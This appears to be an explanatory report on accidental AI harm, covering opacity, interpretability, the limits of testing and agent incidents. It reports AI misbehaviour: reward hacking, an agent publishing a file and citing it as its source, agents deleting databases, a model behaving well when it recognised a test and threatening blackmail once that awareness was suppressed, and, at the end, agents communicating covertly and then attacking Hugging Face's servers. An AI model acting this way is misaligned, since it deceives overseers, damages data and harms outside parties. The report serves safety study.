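# Accidental harm from AI systems that people do not understand and come to depend on

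## What counts as accidental harm from AI?

Accidental harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that was not a goal of the system, its developer or its user. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine a phone app that screens people for skin cancer. Its developers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die because they trusted it and did not see a doctor.

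This kind of harm is much older than AI, and ships, reactors and aircraft have all caused it. AI is a special case partly because of how engineers build it and partly because of how people come to use it.

### Programs that engineers train

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a payroll program pays someone twice, a programmer can look for the line responsible. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is instead a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Engineers call these units neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each connection between two units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. When the network is given a photograph, it receives the image as a long list of numbers. Each layer does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces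 an answer such as "cat".

Before training, the network's answers are useless. Engineers then run a very large number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. After enough rounds, the answers become good. Engineers choose the examples, the size of the network and the measure of error, but they do not choose the individual weights or tell the network which features of a picture matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

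Ordinary safety engineering relies on a control structure that people programmed explicitly, so engineers can look for a faulty line of code. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a trained network's control structure is instead in "inscrutable weights", so the older methods only partly apply.

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text and produces text, code or commands. It first learns to predict the next word, and further training teaches it to answer questions or write software. A plain chatbot only gives answers, such as a draft reply to a customer who asks about a refund. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a sequence of actions, so it could look up the customer's order, return the money and send the email.

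Accidents are harder to correct when an AI system acts than when it only gives answers, because a person can discard a bad answer but may not be able to recall a payment that has already gone out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made this point when few such systems existed. It predicted limited harm from programs that only make recommendations, and more from those that directly control something like an industrial process, where people cannot necessarily correct the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about agents, and says that current techniques lower failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

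### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, most of them then at Google Brain or OpenAI, defined an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". They wanted a definition that engineers could use. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and they thought this led to needless speculation.

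"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. First, the designer may reward the wrong thing. A robot rewarded for detecting no mess could score well by disabling its own vision. Second, the designer may be able to recognise the right result, but checking it often isn't practical, so the robot has to sort lost phones from litter with only occasional help from the phones' owners. Third, the objective may be fine but the learning causes the damage, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or applies habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor.

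All of these are engineering failures. The list doesn't include a manager's decision to release a robot early because a rival is about to release one, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was never meant to cover such decisions. Later writers still saw this omission as a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real cases, with particular attention to what the engineering categories leave out.

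Discussions of AI risk usually pair accidents with misuse, which is harm that a person uses an AI system to cause on purpose. For example, a fraudster might clone a young man's voice from a video and phone his grandmother to ask for money. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) says that dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach, and argues that this division misses a great deal.

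They called what it missed structural risk. Structural harm arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single faulty act. Suppose that job applicants start using language models to send out hundreds of tailored applications each, and swamped employers buy software to filter them. Soon a good candidate can hardly get a person to read her letter, even though every program worked as intended and everyone who used one had a sensible reason.

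Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the three ideas by asking what would have prevented the harm. Someone who thinks in terms of misuse would change the motives or the access of a malicious person. Someone who thinks in terms of accidents would want a more careful or more competent engineer. Both look at the last step before the harm, and both assume that a change in one person's behaviour would have made a real difference. In a structural case it would not. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The railways ran exactly as planned. (Historians still argue over how much they mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit.)

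Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most instructive case is a crash in early 2018, in which a self-driving Uber killed a person. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

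The Uber case was both an accident and a structural harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, explains that a harm can be both because structure is best understood as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contributed to a given case. In the Uber case, they clearly contributed a lot.

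Writing for policymakers, Arnold and Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, kept the word "accident" but broadened its meaning. They describe failures of robustness, where unusual inputs make a system malfunction; failures of specification, where the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted; and failures of assurance, where people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Failures of assurance can involve the people around the system, including operators who have stopped watching it. Arnold and Toner put competitive pressure first among the conditions that make accidents more likely. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which involves no machine learning. Boeing developed the aircraft under extreme time pressure to match an Airbus rival, and two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds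 of people.

More classifications have appeared since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its malfunctions range from invented facts to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses four overlapping areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment is when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though the paper uses "knowingly" very broadly. Mistakes are harms the system causes unknowingly. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might not have the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it, and black out a region.

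After defining mistakes, Shah and colleagues set them aside, for a reason that counts against much of the worry about accidents. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. In their view, it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and it should work about as well for mistakes by AI. They concede that this is partly because they use "severe" to mean large-scale harm to humanity.

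The argument is a good one for problems that testing can catch. Arnold and Toner had doubted that testing can catch very many, since a modern AI system has too many possible states to test them all, and checking a sample of decisions shows how the system behaves on average but not in extreme cases. Shah and colleagues also define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm. That definition doesn't cover a hospital that has slowly lost the ability to work without its software. The hospital's troubles would fall under structural risks, which they also leave out.

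### Does the word "accident" excuse anyone?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) makes a more basic complaint, that neither word describes the risk he fears most. He thinks that most existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final, is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI negligently, with too little regard for the harm to everyone else, because that happens by default with any such technology unless someone regulates it. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, who should have known better and some of whom almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it implies that someone intended the outcome. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are willing to accept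 some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves.

The replies to his post mostly defended the word "accident". John Wentworth said he associates it with a very obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how industrial accidents tend to happen. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounded more forgiving, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes added that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation the term means little more than an unplanned and undesired loss.

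Writers disagree about whether to use the word "accident". Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, reported that road-safety specialists are giving it up for the same reason Krueger gives. When someone proposed "recklessness" as a replacement, Rob Bensinger answered that researchers who do not feel reckless at work would conclude that the risk had nothing to do with them. In a forum post called *Proposal*, another writer disagreed with Krueger and urged people to describe the danger from unaligned AI as a type of accident risk.

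Part of this disagreement is about connotations, which no evidence about AI will settle, but part of it is substantive. Krueger granted that Shah had a point about blame, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as a pair that covers every case, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides and the crossfire wipes out humanity, the machines may have done just what their designers intended, and neither side need be a bad actor. Grace (2020) had raised a similar doubt in *Misalignment and misuse*, suggesting that AI might give one group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not care about.

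A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* uses legal degrees of fault to separate accidents from blameworthy harm. A person may intend a harm, know that it will come as a side effect (oblique intent), know that there is a chance of it (recklessness), or fail to know of a chance he should have known about (negligence). Under this scheme, the law calls a harm an accident only when nobody could have expected him to know. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similarly narrow sense, in which an accident requires good intentions and reasonable safety practices.

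In this report, "accidental" has a wider sense and covers any harm that no person or machine was aiming at. That includes reckless and negligent harm as well as harm that nobody could have foreseen, so someone may still be to blame for an accident. The Uber crash counts, whether or not the engineers were at fault. Oblique intent is harder to classify. A company that sells a product knowing for certain that it will injure people is not aiming at the injuries, but it would be strange to call them accidents.

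### A chain of four links

Another of Arnold and Toner's imagined cases shows how one failure can lead to another. During a bad flu season, New York's hospitals adopt a machine-learning program that directs ambulances to wherever beds will be free. It works very well for two months. Then, at midnight on New Year's Eve, it starts sending patients from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and some die in ambulances stuck outside. The dispatchers notice the odd pattern at the time but do not step in. One of them explains afterwards that the program had made strange decisions before, and they had always turned out well.

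The story contains three of the four links between a technical fault and a loss of control. The program does something that nobody intended. The people responsible cannot trace its output to reasons they can follow, which is called opacity. The supervisors fail to notice that anything is wrong, even with the evidence in front of them. The fourth link is being unable to do without the system. It would have been present if the dispatchers had realised their mistake at one in the morning, but by then no one in the building knew how to assign ambulances by hand.

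Each link can exist without the others:

- **Unintended behaviour** can have a perfectly clear cause. Grey and Segerie recount how OpenAI researchers, while training the language model GPT-2, flipped a plus to a minus in the reward and got a model that wrote fluent and maximally offensive text. They were asleep during the run and found the problem when it ended. The explanation fitted in a sentence.
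- **Opacity** need not do any harm. A network that predicts the shapes of proteins can be unreadable and still right, and chemists can check its predictions in the laboratory.
- **Failure to notice** needs no AI. Investigators have blamed poorly designed displays on much simpler equipment for plane crashes and for collisions of US Navy ships, as Arnold and Toner point out.
- **Inability to do without a system** can last for decades without a disaster. Airlines, stock exchanges and American federal agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960 that any trained programmer can read.

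Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for the whole chain. An experiment can show that doctors overlook a program's errors without showing whether their hospital could switch the program off. The links plausibly make one another worse, since faults that nobody can explain are harder to spot, and unnoticed faults have longer to spread. Some theorists go further and argue that certain complex systems will produce accidents however careful their operators are, or that people could gradually lose their influence over society without any dramatic failure. Those claims need evidence about the links in combination, which is harder to get than evidence about any one of them.

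## Why can't people fully explain what these systems do?

Engineers can print every number inside a neural network and repeat any of its calculations exactly, but they usually can't turn those numbers into reasons a person could follow, such as "the applicant had missed two payments".

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a short formula that adds points for income and subtracts points for missed payments. Each number in the formula has a meaning by itself. If the bank uses a neural network instead, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, age and everything else on the form, and every layer mixes these combinations again. No single weight represents the penalty for missed payments. A unit in the network may respond to several unrelated things, and the representation of any one of them may be spread across several units. Two networks trained on the same data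 can also be equally accurate but calculate their answers differently, so an explanation of one may be wrong about the other.

The size of these networks adds to the difficulty. Someone who read one weight per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to read a billion, and large models have many billions. Translating a network into ordinary code doesn't help much either. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes that one could in principle convert any network into a large tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

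### Secrecy, lack of expertise and scale

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. First, a company may keep its program secret to protect it from competitors or to stop people from gaming it. Disclosure solves this problem, and a court can, for example, order a lender to hand over its formula. Second, people may lack the expertise to read a program they can see, which they can address by getting training or hiring an expert. Third, the scale and form of the computation can prevent even an expert who has the whole program from understanding it.

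Disclosure and technical training don't make a system understandable if it is opaque because of its scale and form. Several companies publish the complete weights of their language models, but specialists who download them still can't usually say why a model gave a particular answer. A rejected applicant would learn something from the bank's short formula, but if the bank disclosed a neural network instead, she would get a very large file of numbers and couldn't work out from it why she was rejected.

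### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method that replaces parts of a model with a more readable imitation, then draws a graph of the steps from prompt to answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

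A newer method comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it works as follows:

1. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed table converts the list into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and high scores mark likely next tokens.
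2. The researchers take the list at a middle layer and calculate how the final lists, for that token and all later ones, would change if they nudged it slightly. The result is a table of slopes, which mathematicians call a Jacobian.
3. Slopes from a single prompt partly reflect that prompt. The researchers therefore average them over many positions in a thousand varied prompts: J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(middle), where h is the list of numbers at a layer.
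4. To read the middle layer during a new task, they multiply its list by J and apply the model's usual last step. This gives a ranking of the words that such an internal state tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The lens detects steps that never appear in the model's output. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence and wrote no arithmetic, but the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one.

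Words like these could be a by-product of the calculation, so the researchers also edited the patterns behind them to see whether the answers changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens before it does. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the answer became 6. Replacing the France pattern with the China pattern changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

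In another test, Gurnee and colleagues divided the model's internal pattern for a concept into the part that the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically made up 6–7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping that part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%, even though they had scaled both edits to the same size.

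This is good evidence that the model uses the readable part, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's internal activity. Variance measures how much the activity changes, not how much those changes matter, so this figure doesn't mean researchers can explain 10% of what the model does. When the researchers removed the readable part, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. The lens can therefore reveal a lot about how the model solves problems with several steps, but much less about everything else. Its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and in its basic form it only covers concepts that fit into a single token.

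People also have to interpret the words the lens lists. While another Claude model was falsifying a data file, the lens showed "realistic". Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an aim of making the fake data plausible. That may be right, but this explanation depends on a person's interpretation of one word.

I know of no overall figure for the share of a model's behaviour that researchers can explain, and the behaviours they have explained are not a random sample.

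According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. This gap is serious because agents' mistakes are harder to undo than those of other AI systems.

Researchers who find a mechanism inside a network can't always control it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists several reasons, including the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate when researchers disable one part. An edit that works on one model may also fail on another. The paper still describes these as open challenges, "not fundamental barriers".

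Some leading researchers have lowered their aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) explained that his team at Google DeepMind no longer pursues complete understanding of a model and instead works on problems where it can measure progress. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda recommended a mix of partial methods, including probes, which are simple classifiers used to find signs of a particular concept in a model's internal activity. Probes can also mislead researchers. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of research from a workshop series on trustworthy language processing, describes probes that seemed to distinguish types of reasoning but had instead detected differences in task format.

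### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" is far easier to read than the model's internal activity. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says monitoring it has helped researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. The article also mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

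A model's written reasoning is fragile evidence of how it reached an answer, because the text is another output of the model and not a log of the computation. One model worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence and left no written trace of the calculation. Training could make the text less reliable. If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it may learn to leave out the plan and cheat anyway. People's accounts of themselves have a similar weakness. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which split-brain patients made up reasons for things they had already done.

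OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts fear "looped" designs, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text, will spread until models' reasoning is completely opaque. This forecast depends on what companies do, and an industry standard could still prevent that outcome.

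### Intellectual debt

People have always used things before knowing why they work. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. In *Intellectual Debt*, first published in 2019, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) compares this to borrowing, because we get an answer now and owe the explanation. He thinks this is often worthwhile, and that refusing a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown would be pedantic. But he worries that machine learning extends this borrowing to almost every field at once.

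It is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual inputs without a theory of why it works. Zittrain describes how MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image classifier identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. He also worries that research will shift towards collecting answers without explaining them. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with predictions that work, while the academics who most want to find the missing theory may never see the systems.

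Unexplained systems become even harder to understand when they use one another's output. If engineers don't know when one program tends to be wrong, they can't design a second program to allow for its errors. Testing each program separately doesn't show how they behave together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten programs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting groups of three or more.

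Zittrain gives the example of a used biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, which two Amazon sellers each listed for more than $1.7 million in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller set its price every day at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together, the two rules raised both prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $100 book past $1.7 million in about six weeks.

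Both rules were simple, as Zittrain acknowledges, so the case is evidence about how rules interact, not about systems that are hard to understand. Eisen could work out the cause with a little arithmetic because each seller used a fixed ratio. He would not have found a fixed ratio if two neural networks had set the prices.

Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" of where society relies on unexplained answers, and academic access to important data sets and algorithms that are now secret. In Burrell's terms, these measures would reduce secrecy but would not make the computation easier to read. Researchers would at least know where explanations are most urgently needed.

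### Is advanced AI incomprehensible in principle?

Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim than Zittrain. He argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will make some decisions that nobody can ever explain in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, can be explained. His argument is mainly about superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains.

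One of his arguments concerns a lender whose network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of every fact and its weight is accurate but useless, and a more useful explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. He supports this with a result about compression. No method can shorten every string of N binary digits without losing information, because there are 2ᴺ such strings and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. If an explanation is a compressed version of a decision and everything behind it, some decisions will have no short explanation.

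The counting proves that some strings are incompressible, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. A useful explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the whole model. If the lender can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income, she learns something exact and important, even though 99 other facts went into the decision. By Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy, engineers can't explain a jet engine either, since no one describes the path of every molecule of air.

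Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He suggests that if decisions are treated as conjectures and explanations as proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. This argument confuses how a program reached an output with whether that output was the best one. A record of the computation already proves that a given input led to a given output, and only the claim that the output was the best one may lack a proof. Yampolskiy concedes that his translation of decisions into conjectures may not preserve their meaning.

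His argument from limited human ability is harder to dismiss. Adults simplify explanations for small children, and a superintelligence might have to do the same for us. We can sometimes check a solution we couldn't have found, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen and then shows a forced checkmate in twelve moves. People can also divide a long explanation among specialists, or use other software to check parts of it. But some plans may be too long or too unfamiliar to check in these ways, and someone given a simplified account may not be able to tell whether it leaves out something important.

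Yampolskiy gives good reasons to doubt that people will ever fully explain everything an advanced system does. His arguments don't rule out learning enough to detect a particular danger, which is a much more modest aim and closer to what Nanda's team is now attempting.

### Can testing stand in for understanding?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, at least in medicine, demanding explanations can do more harm than good. Doctors prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A doctor's judgement is also partly opaque, since she may not be able to say how she weighed a patient's age against his other illnesses. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls the underlying idea a consistency argument, which holds that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

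London also argues that plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements were more likely to get cancer and to die than those in the control group. When theories are this unreliable, London would rather trust a careful trial. If an unreadable program detects more disease than a readable one, insisting on the readable one means missing some patients' illnesses.

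Critics often cite a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under existing care, and that hospitals should use a program only for the exact task on which someone has validated it. That rule is sound, but somebody has to notice when the task has changed, and a readable model makes this easier.

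A separate dispute concerns explanations that a second, simpler program supplies afterwards. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues point out that such explanations only approximate the original program, which still makes the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even approximations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box programs that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations.

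London's case is strongest when the task is narrow, the program stays the same, the patients resemble those in the trial, and errors show up quickly. A program that looks for eye disease in retinal photographs can meet all these conditions. London also wants hospitals to test programs on varied data and keep auditing them after adoption.

The argument is weaker under new conditions, because a trial in one population may not predict results in another. It is also weaker for new versions of a system. An aspirin tablet bought next year will contain the same molecule, but developers often update their models. *From Interpretability to Control* reports a proof by Bakman and colleagues that testing a model's outputs at one point in time can't guarantee that it will remain aligned after an update, so an updated model needs new tests. A possible reason is that two networks with different weights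 may give identical answers today, but further training acts on the weights and so could change the two networks differently.

Testing can miss rare failures even if nothing changes afterward. If a program fails with probability p in each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect record in 3,000 cases can therefore only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. Drug trials have the same limitation, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval. An AI system can be riskier because every copy has the same fault, and one unusual event may trigger it everywhere at once.

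Testing also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as outside it, which is true of pills but may not be true of language models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" in its internal activity before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, and Anthropic concludes only that awareness of the test may partly explain the earlier good behaviour. A tester who saw only the model's answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

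## How do AI systems do harm that nobody intended?

Engineers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train an AI system to score well on something close to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a boat-racing program from about ten years ago. The program earned rewards for hitting targets and learned to hit the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what people wanted the measure to capture.

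The problem with the boat was easy to see, but such problems are harder to spot when the measure is nearly right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected American patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on each patient to estimate how ill they were. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm missed many Black patients who needed help. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the proportion of Black patients it identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

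The algorithm was good at predicting spending, the task its developers had set, so checking its predictions against actual spending would not have revealed the problem. To find it, the developers would have had to compare its scores with patients' actual illnesses, separately for each group.

More capable systems find less obvious shortcuts. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package. The agent used a flaw in the testing setup to get the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. A grader that looks only at the finished work can't distinguish a copy from a program the agent wrote itself. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that also assess how an agent did the task.

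### Conditions that differ from training

A system can also learn a pattern that holds in its training examples but not elsewhere. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was highly accurate, but it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in the training images. If a clinic photographed every mole next to a ruler, such a program could frighten many healthy people by classifying their benign moles as malignant.

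The researchers could have found the fault by cropping out the rulers, or adding them to pictures of harmless moles, and checking whether the system's answers changed. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the ruler was a useful clue there.

In 2025, researchers at Apple tested language models on arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. Every model they tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals. Newer models may well solve this one, but changing a detail that shouldn't matter is still a good test.

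Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had been trained on the earlier problems. Questions that were not in the training data give a better idea of how a model will do on new work.

### Confident false statements

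A language model learns to produce likely text, and a fluent summary of a book can be likely text whether or not the book exists. *Jagged Intelligence* notes that models which summarise real books accurately also summarise imaginary ones just as confidently. A reader therefore cannot tell from the tone which summaries are invented. If a pharmacist asks whether two drugs are safe together and the model invents a reassuring study, the answer may look just like a correct one.

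Developers can look for this before release by asking the model about invented books, drugs and court cases, and counting how often it answers that it has no information. Users can look up the sources it cites, but that may not be enough with an agent that can publish things. Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian news report, describes an OpenAI agent that couldn't find a source for its answer, so it put a file online and cited that. A user who followed the reference would have found a real file and needed to check who had posted it and when.

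### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which patients have it or will develop it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations. Sánchez reports that the model had an area under the curve of only 0.63.

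For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the model gives the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would achieve 50%, and a perfect model 100%. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases that the model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every alert threshold. The area under the curve therefore measures how well the model ranks patients, whichever threshold a hospital chooses.

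At the threshold the researchers examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 in every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and that the model would catch 22 of those cases, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

Hospitals used the model routinely without realising how poorly it performed. Sánchez attributes this to doctors and nurses seeing alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't let them judge how a model performs across a population. One false alarm is unremarkable, and a missed case produces no alert for anyone to investigate. If a doctor diagnoses the sepsis herself, the patient gets treated and nobody considers that the model missed it.

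Measuring the model's accuracy required someone to compare its scores with the patients' diagnoses. A hospital could have done this by running the model in the background for a few months with the alerts hidden. The validation covered only one hospital network, and the model may have done better or worse elsewhere, so each hospital has good reason to check.

Developers can do this kind of counting before a product reaches patients. In a prospective trial of 900 people with diabetes, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease caught 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of the people without it.

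### Doing more than the user asked

People leave most of the limits on a request unspoken. Someone who asks a colleague to tidy up old files doesn't add that the customer database should be kept. In April 2026, a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. The Russian news outlet РИАМО describes a case that month at the company PocketOS, where an agent deleted the working database and its backups despite safety instructions (*ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*).

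*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to РИАМО, Cyera started with 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It confirmed actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 with deleted data. We can't calculate from these numbers how often agents go wrong, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble or how many failures companies did not disclose.

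The agents almost always had access to a command line or code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. Cyera sells security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because an agent told not to delete anything can still delete things. A company could find out what an agent is able to delete beforehand by listing its permissions and testing it on a copy of the database.

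### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software, to decide which safeguards they needed. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

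OpenAI later invited outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that 30–40% of the practice programs were impossible to break into by the method the instructions required. The test's designers hadn't intended this.

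Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

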